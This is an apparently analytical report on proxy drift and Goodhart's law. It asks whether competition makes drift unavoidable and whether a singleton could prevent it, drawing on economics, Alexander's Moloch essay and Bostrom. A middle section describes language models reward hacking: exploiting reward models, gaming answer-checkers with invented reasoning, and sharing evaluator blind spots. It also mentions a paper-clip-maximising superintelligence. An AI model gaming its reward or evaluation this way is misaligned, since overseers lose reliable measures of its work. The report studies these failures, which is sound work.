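# Whether competition makes proxy drift unavoidable, and whether a single controlling agent could prevent it

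## Proxies, competitors and the claim that drift cannot be avoided

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly. Investors look at a company's profit because they cannot see how much good it does its customers. Universities look at which journals publish a researcher's work because they cannot easily tell what the work is worth. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have described how people whose pay or rank depends on a proxy begin to pursue the proxy and neglect what it stood for.

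A stronger claim is that independent actors competing on a proxy must drift away from what people actually want. On this view, none of them can stop the drift alone, and only a single agent with no rivals, able to enforce the goal on everyone, could. Scott Alexander argued this at length in his blog post *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), and his version is set out below. It uses several words that people take in more than one sense, especially "unavoidable", so those are defined first.

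### A school and its test

Parents want schools to teach their children to read, reason and find things out. That is the goal, which is what people actually want, whether or not anyone can measure it. A ministry of education cannot observe these abilities directly, so it sets a test every spring and funds schools by the results. The test score is the proxy, which is the measure actually used to decide who gets rewarded, ranked or kept on.

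For a while, test scores match learning well enough, since children who have learned a lot tend to do well on tests. Then a few teachers notice that an hour spent drilling old exam papers raises scores more than an hour spent reading a novel, so they drop the novels. This is proxy drift, in which behaviour moves over time towards what scores on the proxy and away from what serves the goal. A test can be poor from its first day without any drift, since drift begins when people change what they do because of the test.

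Something very similar happened in Texarkana. *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (Campbell, 1979) describes how contractors brought teaching machines into schools there to help children who had fallen behind. Their pay depended on how much each pupil's score rose on an achievement test, and they turned out to be teaching the answers to particular items on the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was better scores on that one test, so they had done what they had promised. Most people thought this scandalous. The contractors were treating the proxy as if it were the goal.

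Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, drew a general rule from cases of this kind, and versions of it go back to 1969. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the processes it was supposed to monitor. One of his police examples shows damage to both the indicator and the work it measures. Some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably never committed. These confessions made the clearance rate less accurate and the courts less just.

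The British economist Charles Goodhart had published a narrower version in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original claim that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people now know Goodhart's law in a looser form, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes as an adage: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". From here on, "Goodhart's law" means this looser form with "tends to" added, because people disagree about how often and how far a measure fails.

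Neither Goodhart's nor Campbell's argument depends on competition. A central bank has no rival at home, and a single contractor in Texarkana would have had the same reason to teach the test as several. Competition here means that an actor's reward or survival depends on how its proxy score compares with the scores of others. Schools compete if the ministry closes the bottom tenth each year, but not if it pays every school a fixed sum for each point.

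### What "unavoidable" might mean

Someone who calls proxy drift unavoidable could be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that there is a permanent gap between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the simplest model of this gap, in which the measure equals the goal plus random noise. Anyone who picks the highest scores on the measure is selecting partly for the goal and partly for lucky noise. Suppose that real learning and luck vary equally across schools, and that both follow a normal distribution. Then a school that scores 10 points above average on a test is, on average, 5 points above average in learning. A school that scores 20 points above average is, on average, 10 points above in learning, so the gap between score and learning doubles from 5 points to 10. Manheim and Garrabrant say this effect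 "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure.

In the example, however, learning went up. The school with the higher score is still the better bet for a parent, though by less than the score suggests. No teacher changed anything, so by the definition above there has been no drift.

A much more alarming claim is that the gap grows until the goal has no weight in what people do. In the school, every hour that could go to test preparation would then be spent on it. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) describes a pressure of this kind. In the paper's computer simulation, cultural evolution would by itself "enforce fully proxy-oriented practices". Intrinsic motivation, the weight an actor gives to the goal for its own sake, can hold this pressure back in the model.

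Braganza and three colleagues later surveyed cases from neuroscience, economics and ecology in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024). They argue that rewarding or selecting by an imperfect proxy always creates a pressure that tends to make the proxy a worse guide to the goal. The dead rats in the title refer to a city that paid rat catchers by the tail, where tailless rats soon appeared, presumably left alive to breed. In a plain-language account for the University of Bonn (2023), however, the researchers say that this pressure does not necessarily make the measure useless, and that much of their work is about what limits it.

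An actor can give the goal no weight and still serve it. A head teacher who cares only about scores may find that the surest way to raise them is to teach children to read. Proxy fidelity here means how far behaviour aimed only at the proxy still serves the goal. Total drift could be fairly harmless if fidelity stays high, but even modest drift could do a lot of damage if it is low.

Mathematical work on Goodhart's law has started to separate these outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign form, defined by two conditions on the cases in which M exceeds some threshold m. As m rises towards the highest value M can take, the correlation between G and M among those cases falls to zero, while the average of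 G among them rises to its maximum. For example, if every child in all the top-scoring schools has learned everything the school could teach, the remaining differences in score are pure luck. They can't help a parent choose among those schools, but the children's learning is about as high as it can be. In the paper's strong form, the average of G falls to its minimum instead.

The last claim is that no actor can stop the drift alone, which leaves open how far the drift goes. Alexander gives a good example from science. A better statistical technique exists, and most researchers might be glad if everyone adopted it. But any scientist who switches alone makes her own results less striking and confuses her colleagues, so each waits for the others to switch. Science remains quite productive, but at a lower standard than scientists would choose.

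Alexander himself makes a similar distinction. He argues that where competition is intense enough, anyone who keeps a value that could be traded for an advantage dies out, which is total drift. Where competition is weaker, as in science or legislatures, he sees only "a perverse failure to optimize", in which the actors are stuck but much of the goal survives. It is therefore possible to accept that people are often stuck in this way and still doubt that they usually lose the whole goal.

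### Who the single agent is

The proposed remedy is similarly ambiguous. A single controlling agent is a decision-maker that has no rival and can enforce a goal on everyone below it. If one body took over every school in the country, the effect on the children would depend on what sort of body it was.

A single controlling agent might have the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. For example, it might want children to learn, be able to recognise learning, and act on what it sees without relying on a score. A private tutor with one pupil and no exam to prepare for is about the closest everyday example.

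Or it might have no rivals and still work to a score, because whoever set it up told it to raise the national test average. Having no rivals gives it no reason to bring back the novels. Manheim and Garrabrant's basic model has a similar actor, a lone regulator who has a true goal but knows too little about the world to act on anything except the proxy. In one of the futures Alexander fears, a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human) likewise devotes everything it can reach to an arbitrary target such as paper clips, because people failed to direct it properly.

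Or the body might sincerely want children to learn but have twenty thousand schools to run. It cannot observe every classroom, so it pays head teachers by their results. Economists call a party that sets rewards for others the principal, and those who do the work its agents. In this case, the "single controlling agent" is a principal in the economists' sense, and the head teachers are its agents. The body has no competitors, but the head teachers may still compete with one another on test scores.

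Campbell's Soviet examples show what can happen then. The Soviet state had rivals abroad, but no other owner of nail factories competed with it at home. Its planners had several useful measures of a factory's output, and each distorted production once it became the official target. When the target was total weight, a nail factory made its largest nails, and when it was the number of items, it made its smallest. When it was monetary value, factories kept to one product to avoid losing time retooling. The country ended up with a surplus of goods it did not need and a shortage of those it did.

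A single agent on the largest scale is usually called a "singleton". Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom says that a world government on Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

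In other ways the concept is broad. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could contain an enormous number of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal state does. Bostrom also allows for one with no ruler, in which a self-enforcing moral code spreads to everybody. (The phrase "single controlling agent" is narrower because it always implies a decision-maker.) In his account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, and his case for wanting one rests on that ability. But he also says that they could be good, bad or neutral. The term describes a singleton's power, and a singleton might hold the goal itself, work to a score, or rule through scores.

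### Alexander's argument in six premises

Alexander published his essay on the blog Slate Star Codex on 30 July 2014. He uses the name of Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice whom the poet Allen Ginsberg made a figure for modern civilisation, for a process that nobody controls and that may continue even when everyone caught up in it wants it to end. He calls these situations multipolar traps and gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer, and the displacement of hunter-gatherers by farmers. In each, he argues, a competition rewards some quantity, and competitors get a chance to gain more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who take the chance prosper, and the rest die out.

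The proxy is easiest to see in the example of an Ethiopian coffee plantation that competes with other plantations to sell to Americans. At first the competition does a lot of good. If the owner lets quality fall too far, Americans will stop buying his coffee, and if he cuts wages too far, Ethiopians will stop working for him. Then the growers discover a toxic pesticide that raises yields but makes coffee drinkers ill. The drinkers don't know about it, and the government has not yet regulated it. Selling coffee to Americans used to be nearly the same as giving them what they want, but now the two differ slightly.

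With the growers as illustration, the argument runs as follows.

1. Competition runs on an imperfect proxy. Growers survive by what they sell and what it costs them, while the goal is coffee that people enjoy and that does them no harm. Braganza holds this premise in general form: competitive social systems, he writes, "by necessity rely on imperfect proxy measures".
2. Some practices raise the proxy at the goal's expense. Spraying raises the yield and harms the customer, who cannot tell.
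3. Those who adopt such practices win. A grower who sprays has more coffee to sell from the same land and can undercut his neighbours.
4. The others imitate them or disappear. This is selection, the process that keeps and copies the actors or practices with high proxy scores while the rest vanish. Greed is not required: Alexander's point is that competition replaces the scrupulous grower with somebody who will spray.
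5. No one can stop this alone. A hold-out, meaning a competitor that keeps serving the goal while its rivals chase the proxy, loses its buyers, and Americans go on drinking the same coffee as before. (Some replies attack the argument here, such as Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, which objects to an apparent assumption of complete selfishness.)
6. A single controlling agent escapes premises 3 to 5. It has no rival to undercut it, so it loses no contest by banning the pesticide, and nobody can go on spraying in defiance of it.

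Alexander says four things still hold the process back: spare resources, physical limits on how much anyone can get out of people, the need for sellers and politicians to please customers and voters, and coordination. He expects technology to weaken the first three. A coffee-picking robot, for instance, removes a plantation owner's reason to keep his workers content.

That leaves coordination, by which he means agreements and some way to enforce them. Governments provide both, as do guilds, schools and circles of friends on a smaller scale. He worries that the people inside these institutions also compete, for jobs, votes and standing, and can fall into traps of their own. He thinks a monarch would be free of that, having "permanently won all competitions", but he grants that everyone else would then depend on one man's whim, and that the man might be Stalin. Ruling a single country would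 not be enough either, because other countries would still compete with it. He therefore calls for a "Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values", and he thinks a superintelligent machine could be one.

This Gardener must be a singleton, or rivals will draw it back into the contest, and it must also hold the goal itself. Premise 6 includes only the first condition. Being a singleton frees the agent from the three premises that involve rivals, but the first two premises must be dealt with in some other way. An agent with no competitors may still have to steer by an imperfect measure, and there may still be practices that raise the measure at the goal's expense.

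## How a proxy comes apart from its goal when there is only one agent

Even if the ministry in the school example had only one school to run, it would have to rely on the test, and doing so could still lead it away from what parents want. Manheim and Garrabrant describe three ways a lone actor's measure can fail: regressional, extremal and causal. They also describe adversarial failures, which need a second party with its own aims. The regressional failure is the effect of luck described earlier, where anyone who picks the highest scores is selecting partly for lucky errors.

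An extremal failure occurs when selecting for a high score leads to conditions where the earlier relationship between score and goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read correctly in ordinary weather but too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Someone who has learned from ordinary winds how much damage to expect at each reading will then underestimate the damage from a storm. This kind of failure can also happen when the gauge is accurate. Wind speed varies with height differently near the ground than it does above the atmospheric boundary layer, the layer of air that the ground affects, so a rule learned at low altitude fails higher up.

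In a causal failure, the actor's own intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A company finds that the wind over an empty plain is strong and fills the plain with windmills, which then slow the wind. The company may have understood the plain well before it started building. Similarly, when a teacher drills pupils in general exam technique, they do better on every test, but one test result becomes a weaker guide to the next because the pupils no longer differ much in technique. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the pupils may be no worse off. If the teacher instead alters the marks, the marks no longer reflect learning at all.

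An actor that keeps looking for higher-scoring ways of working, and adopts the best it has found so far, will drift as the search widens. Choosing once from a fixed set of options isn't drift. How much harm drift does depends on the kind of errors in the score.

### Picking the highest of many scores

Suppose a head teacher with no competitors wants to hire one good teacher and picks the applicant who scores highest on a trial lesson. Each applicant's score M is their real ability G plus an error. Ability and error are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

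With 10 applicants, the winner has an average score of 2.18 and an average ability of 1.09. With 1,000 applicants, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. Ability makes up half of the winning score in both cases because ability and error vary by the same amount. But the gap between score and ability grows from 1.09 to 2.29, so a head who took the score at face value would be more disappointed by the teacher chosen from 1,000 applicants than by the one chosen from 10.

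The second teacher is still much better than the first. If the head could see ability directly, the best of 10 applicants would average 1.54 and the best of 1,000 would average 3.24. Choosing by score therefore gets the school about 71% of what it would get with perfect knowledge, however many people apply. Even so, apart from the time interviews take, the head never has a reason to stop looking at more applicants.

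Among the very highest scorers, the score does become a poor guide to who is better than whom. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that with normal errors the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates fades to zero, though extremely slowly. They assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. As the threshold m rises, the average goal among options scoring above m approaches

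m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

In the hiring example a and b are 1 and c is 0, which gives half of m. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume in their proof that the goal varies more than the error, which makes the fraction positive. Without that assumption the fraction can be negative, but only if the score was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and nobody would have chosen such a score as a proxy. So if goal and error are jointly normal and the proxy starts out positively correlated with the goal, a higher score continues to predict a higher value of the goal under any amount of selection.

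### When a few errors are enormous

Very large errors are extremely rare in a normal distribution but much more common in a heavy-tailed one. Under a power law, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by the same number however large the error already is.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that errors of this kind can reverse the comforting result. In their example, the goal's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the proxy is that value plus a power-law error. As selection gets stricter, the average goal value among the selected options rises, peaks, and then falls back to its level without selection.

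Suppose the error is always at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds any larger x is (0.1/x)³. Over all the options, score and goal have a correlation of 0.96, so most people would call the score an excellent proxy. With no selection, the goal averages 0.50. It averages 0.92 among the top 5% of scores, but only 0.67 among the top one in 2,700 and 0.53 among the top one in 850,000. (For options scoring above m, where m is at least 1.1, the average is m/(2m − 1).) The average falls because the goal can add at most 1 to a score. A score of 10 must therefore include an error of at least 9, and an error that large is almost as likely to accompany a bad option as a good one.

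As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% can be counterproductive. This threshold is conservative, since in the example above the goal keeps improving until about the top 8%.

Here the chooser ends up no worse off than someone who picks at random. For the chooser to do worse than that, bad options must also have larger errors than good ones. For example, a fraudulent company can report any profit it likes, so frauds may be heavily over-represented among the companies reporting the highest profits. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when errors depend on the goal in this way, selection can make the goal worse without limit. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a case where the goal cannot go below zero and large errors tend to accompany low values of it. In that case, stricter selection drives the average value of the goal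 down to zero.

An actor can also create large errors when its actions change the thing it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has already seen. The designer picks one of 100,000 algorithms using a measure that underestimates this shift. Across all the algorithms, the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measured score, 61,099, scores only 986 on the goal, while the best available scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple example is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a lone designer can choose very badly even when the proxy correlates strongly with the goal.

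Whether real proxies have errors like these is mostly unknown. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that for general-purpose AI nobody can find out in advance, because knowing how the errors behave at the extremes would require a formula for the goal, and a developer who had one wouldn't need the proxy. They conclude that the harmful case is a "plausible default" and that developers should therefore limit how hard they optimise. Their argument that nobody can know in advance is persuasive. Their case for treating harm as the default is weaker, since not knowing which case applies is no reason to think the worst one typical. They also argue that a system's behaviour can go wrong along any of the many dimensions the proxy ignores, but that doesn't by itself make the errors heavy-tailed.

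### Training one model on one reward

Language model developers face the same problem with one learner and no competitors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. The score is a proxy for the goal, which is to give answers that really serve people.

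Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, optimising a proxy that leaves out some of the features that matter can be arbitrarily bad. In 2023 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained a reward model on labels from a "gold standard" reward and optimised a language model against it, which let them measure the proxy and the goal separately. Performance on the gold standard rose and then fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fall was gentler for larger reward models and for those with more training data.

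Karwowski and colleagues measured how often such a fall happens. They built small simulated worlds, such as grids for an agent to cross, gave each a true reward, and made proxies by blending that reward with a random one. Then they optimised each proxy increasingly hard. The true reward peaked and then declined in 19.3% of their experiments, which is often enough to worry about. In the rest, it never fell, even when the proxy was pushed to its maximum.

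They also explain this geometrically. Each possible policy (a rule for what to do in each situation) is represented as a point inside a solid with flat faces, and each reward as a direction. If the proxy and goal point in broadly similar directions, moving in the proxy's direction increases both rewards at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't go straight on. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy reward, and this may reduce the goal reward. The smaller the angle between the two reward directions, the less likely such a reduction is.

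Karwowski and colleagues' rule for stopping early prevented every decline when it was given a correct upper limit on the angle between proxy and goal. But it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it has to stop as soon as performance on any goal within that angle might begin to fall.

A reward model can do well in testing and still be a poor target for optimization. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers. The language model gives a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a bad one 2%. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Anyone testing the reward model on ordinary output will mostly see it rank good answers above mediocre ones, because the bad answer, which it scores highest,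 is rare.

Suppose the language model now writes n answers and we keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n sampling. Average acceptability is 0.74 with one answer and 0.84 with five, because the highest-scoring answer is usually the good one. It falls to 0.81 with 10 answers and 0.47 with 100, because with 100 there is an 87% chance that the bad answer appears at least once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the rise and fall found by Gao, Schulman and Hilton also occurs under both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says more generally that a reward model can be accurate on average and still mislead, because optimisation concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates.

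Developers usually penalise a language model for moving too far from its starting point, which works a little like stopping training early. This penalty can also fail. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a proof that if rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a policy with an enormous proxy score, a small penalty and a low true reward.

Another hope was to replace human opinion with automatic checks, such as running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that a check of the final answer still gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. They also suggest that when developers keep updating a model and its evaluator together, the two may end up with the same blind spots. Their overall explanation, the "Proxy Compression Hypothesis", is that reward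 hacking comes from reducing a complicated goal to a simple score and then optimizing hard for that score.

### Two tasks and one measurement

Economists had studied a version of this problem long before, in connection with pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, analysed a principal who hires an agent to do several tasks. In the simplest case, the agent divides effort between a task the principal can measure and one the principal can't. A bonus on the measured task makes the agent work harder at it, partly by taking effort away from the other. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* page on Holmström's work gives the example of teachers paid by test scores who spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking.

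It can therefore be best to pay a fixed wage even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes another remedy, which is to split the job so that one teacher earns a bonus for mathematics scores and another gets a plain salary. A sole employer is free to use either remedy, but competition for workers may prevent other employers from doing so.

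Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI systems. Their preprint claims to prove that any optimised AI agent will neglect whatever its evaluation leaves out. The central result, Proposition 1, rests on four assumptions:

- The work has at least two qualities that matter.
- The evaluation covers fewer qualities than that.
- The agent responds to the evaluation.
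- The agent has a limited amount of effort to spend.

Each quality has a value to the principal, w, and each measured quality has a weight in the evaluation, r, which is above zero. The number λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives, and the rest comes from the principal's own values, to the extent that the agent has taken them on. (This second part is intrinsic motivation.) The agent then behaves as if each quality had an effective weight:

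- λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality
- (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured quality

More effort always produces more quality, but with diminishing returns. Proposition 1 states that if λ is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the principal wants, and the principal gets less value than the same effort could have produced.

The proof compares the agent's effective weight on each quality with the true value w. The ratio is 1 − λ for unmeasured qualities and higher for measured ones. An agent making the most of its effort divides it so that the last hour spent on each quality adds the same value, by the agent's own weights. Suppose it gave some unmeasured quality at least as much effort as the principal wants. Because it weights measured qualities relatively more heavily, it would have to give each of them more than the principal wants, and every other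 unmeasured quality at least as much. The total would exceed the effort available, so the agent must give every unmeasured quality less than the principal wants. Because returns diminish, only one division of effort is best for the principal, and any other is worth less.

The argument also requires the first small amount of effort on any quality to be extremely productive, so that neither the principal nor the agent would abandon a quality completely. Wang and Huang discuss this condition but leave it out of the proposition. Without it, both might put all their effort into the same quality, and nothing would be lost.

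A case with two tasks shows how large the loss can be. The agent has one unit of effort to divide between them, and e units of effort on either task produce 2√e units of quality. Both tasks are worth 1 to the principal, who would like the effort split evenly. The evaluation covers only one task, with a reward weight of 1.

| λ | Effort on the measured task | Effort on the unmeasured task | Value lost |
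|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1% | 23% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 29% |

At λ = 0.5, for instance, the effective weights are 1 and 0.5. With this production function, effort is proportional to the square of each weight, so the split is 1 to 0.25, or 80% to 20%.

The proposition holds in the rows for both λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.9, but at 0.1 the principal would hardly notice the distortion. We can infer very little about the amount of distortion from a proof that it is inevitable. Even an agent that cares only about the evaluation delivers 71% of the possible value here, because the values of the two tasks are added together and neither task can do harm. If the job were worthless without the unmeasured task, as with a bridge that looks finished but has no bolts, the same agent would deliver nothing.

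Wang and Huang also propose the ratio of effective weight to true value as an index that developers could compute before releasing a system. They claim that if this ratio is below 1 for a measured quality, the agent will give that quality too little effort. The two-task case contradicts this claim, because effort depends on a task's weight relative to the other tasks. If the reward weight is lowered to 0.8 and λ stays at 0.5, the ratio for the measured task is 0.9, yet the agent still spends 76% of its effort there.

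A more basic objection to the word "any" in Wang and Huang's claim is that an evaluation can have fewer dimensions than the work without leaving out any of its qualities, which they assume is impossible. An examiner, for example, can read a whole essay and give it one mark. If that mark gave every quality its proper weight, r would equal w throughout, and the agent would do exactly what the principal wants at any value of λ. Wang and Huang reply that a single score can steer an agent in only one direction, but that is enough if the direction is right. In practice nobody knows how to construct such a mark for complicated work, so their result still describes most evaluations well. But neither their result nor the Proxy Compression Hypothesis follows merely from a score being simpler than the thing it scores.

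The preprint's other main result concerns AI agents that use tools. Every pair of tools can interact, and each interaction is one more quality to get right, so 10 tools may bring 55 qualities and 100 tools 5,050. Unless spending on evaluation grows just as fast, the share of qualities it covers shrinks towards zero. Wang and Huang conclude that the damage grows "structurally and without bound", but this assumes that less coverage always means more distortion, which Proposition 1 doesn't establish. For a large number of equally valued tasks, with the same production function, λ = 0.5 and a reward weight of 1 on each measured task, the principal loses 5.7% of the value when a third of the tasks are measured but only 0.5% when 1% are, because so little of the work can draw effort away from the rest. The conclusion does hold if the reward becomes more concentrated as coverage shrinks. With a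 reward weight of 100 on each task in that measured 1%, the loss is about 80%.

All of these losses occur only when λ is above zero. At λ = 0 the agent has the same weights as the principal and divides its effort as the principal would, whether or not anyone is measuring. Having no rivals doesn't reduce λ to zero, and neither does having power over everyone else. For example, a ministry might care only about children's learning and still employ head teachers whose λ is 0.9.

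## What is added when reward depends on beating others

A ministry of education could pay schools £1,000 for each point their pupils gain on tests, or it could divide a fixed fund among schools in proportion to those points. Either way, head teachers have a reason to drill pupils on old exam papers. But one school's gains reduce what other schools receive only when the fund is fixed.

Suppose two schools share a fund of £200,000 in proportion to the points each gains. In the first year, each gains 100 points and gets £100,000. The next year, both replace novels with drilling and each gains 120 points. The children lose the novels, but each school still gets £100,000 because its share is still half. A school that kept its novels while the other dropped them would have got about £91,000. Under the fixed rate, each school would have earned another £20,000 for the extra points.

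Relative reward has advantages, though. If the test is unusually hard one year, every school's score falls, but a ranking of the schools hardly changes. Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen argued in 1981 that when measuring each person's output is expensive or imprecise, paying people by rank can lead them to put in an efficient amount of effort. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies their framework to doctoral admissions, where top programmes have a roughly fixed number of places in the short run, so applicants have to outdo one another to get in. The case for rewarding rank is much weaker when people can rise in ways other than doing more of the real work.

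### The rat race

Economists' classic example comes from Akerlof's *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race and Other Woeful Tales* (1976). He says in the introduction that information is costly, so people judge one another by a few characteristics that are easy to observe. He calls these characteristics indicators, and they serve as proxies.

In his theory of screening, Joseph Stiglitz used the example of an assembly line on which nobody can tell how much any one person produces without a very expensive examination. Everyone earns the group's average output, so an able worker wants able companions. She can get them by choosing a line that runs too fast for less able workers to bear, even if it is also faster than she would like.

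van Boxtel (2022), in *The Rat Race Revisited*, works through a simple version in which firms set the pace. Here it is with some easy numbers. A large firm and a small firm have one vacancy each. At the small firm an able worker would produce 80 and an ordinary worker 40, and either of them could earn 30 by working alone. The small firm hires the ordinary worker for 30 and keeps 10. It would pay the able worker up to 70, since that would also leave it with 10, so the large firm has to offer her 70 to get her.

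If the large firm could see who was able, the able worker would take the job and keep the full 70. But it can't, and the ordinary worker would also apply at that wage. The firm therefore adds a difficult task it has no use for. Each unit of difficulty takes effort equivalent to 1 in wages for the ordinary worker and half as much for the able worker. At a difficulty of 40, the ordinary worker would be left with 30, which he has already, so he doesn't apply. The able worker takes the job and is left with 50, and nobody receives the 20 she loses. The difficulty has to match the difference between the two wages, so a larger difference wastes more effort.

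The proxy here remains accurate, because the able worker does the hard task and the ordinary worker doesn't, as the firm intended. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) defines a rat race in effort as an equilibrium in which people work harder than they would if everyone knew their ability. In its model, too, abler people always produce the higher signal. A measure can therefore stay accurate while leading people to put in a great deal of extra effort. Checking only whether test scores still predict learning would miss that effort.

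Making the test harder doesn't obviously help. Applicants won't go as far when each further step takes more effort, but *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) points out that the lower steps also take more effort. The paper also finds that when competition for prizes is stronger, competitors use up more of the prizes' value in trying to win them.

Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, found a rat race in large law firms. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants the others to like working very hard. They can't observe that inclination directly in junior lawyers, so they consider billable hours when deciding on promotions. Junior lawyers respond by working inefficiently long hours.

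But the long hours may also be useful. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* (Barlevy and Neal, 2017) offers a model in which neither the firm nor the young lawyers themselves know at first who would make a good partner. The more tasks the lawyers do, the more of the good ones the firm discovers. If good partners are productive enough, a planner who could assign everyone's workload would also choose long hours. Barlevy and Neal find that among lawyers with roughly ten years' experience, those who leave private practice or the partnership track cut their hours significantly, even though their hourly pay often rises. This is good evidence that the long hours served as an audition for partnership, but it doesn't show that the audition required so many hours.

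In a model by Bengt Holmström, young workers put in extra effort to look talented, even though it fools nobody. Employers expect the effort and discount for it, so on average the workers look no more talented than before. But a worker who eased off alone would look less talented than she is, because her employer would still apply the discount.

*Signaling Design* (Camboni, Niu and colleagues, 2025) has a result that favours a single controller. It compares a monopolist school with schools that compete for students, who use school to show employers what they can do. The monopolist maximises social welfare. Competing schools monitor effort more informatively to attract able students, who then waste more effort trying to stand out, so in this model a better measure leads to more waste. However, competition also lowers fees, and students are not necessarily better off under the monopolist, even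 though total welfare is higher.

### Pulling rivals down

A salesman on a fixed commission gains nothing when a colleague does badly. If the firm instead gives a prize to whichever of them sells more, preventing five of his colleague's sales helps him as much as making five more of his own. Economists call this kind of competition, where pay depends on rank, a tournament.

Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, write a contestant's expected payoff as

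w₂ + p × (w₁ − w₂) − c,

where w₁ is the winner's prize, w₂ is what a loser gets, p is the chance of winning, and c is the cost of effort and sabotage together. Effort raises p by improving the contestant's own performance, and sabotage raises it by damaging someone else's. Since everyone gets at least w₂, only the gap between the prizes gives anyone a reason to do either. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, concluded that where pay depends on comparisons, it is efficient for firms to compress it somewhat, because this reduces uncooperative behaviour. The price is that people also have less reason to work.

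When reward depends on rank, salesmen can have a reason to sabotage each other even if each one's figures record exactly how much he has done for the firm. The firm wants a large total, but rank depends only on the differences between salesmen, so a salesman can improve his rank by ruining a colleague's sale. Rank is therefore an imperfect proxy for the total even when every individual score is accurate. The firm could remove the reason for sabotage by going back to a fixed commission, while keeping the same number of salesmen.

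Chowdhury and Gürtler's best-known example is Microsoft, which rated employees against one another under its chief executive Steve Ballmer. Those at the top got bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer reported that people openly sabotaged each other's work and also did so subtly, by withholding information from colleagues. This evidence is anecdotal, but a more systematic survey of Australian employees by Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey (1998) found that people helped each other less when their own pay depended on relative performance. Laboratory experiments and studies of sport had similar results. There were hardly any field studies outside sport by 2015, because people rarely leave a record of sabotage.

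Sabotage takes up the saboteurs' time and spoils other contestants' work. People who expect sabotage also put in less effort. Saboteurs aim mostly at the ablest contestant, so the best candidates may not enter, and someone less able will then win a contest meant to select the best.

Whoever uses the results may also end up with worse information. Female satin bowerbirds choose mates partly by the decorated structures, called bowers, that males build. Males often destroy their rivals' bowers, and a female can learn very little from a wrecked bower about its builder.

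### How much drift do rivals add?

The following model, devised for this report, is meant to separate the effect of having rivals from the effect of earning more for a higher proxy score. Its numbers are only illustrative.

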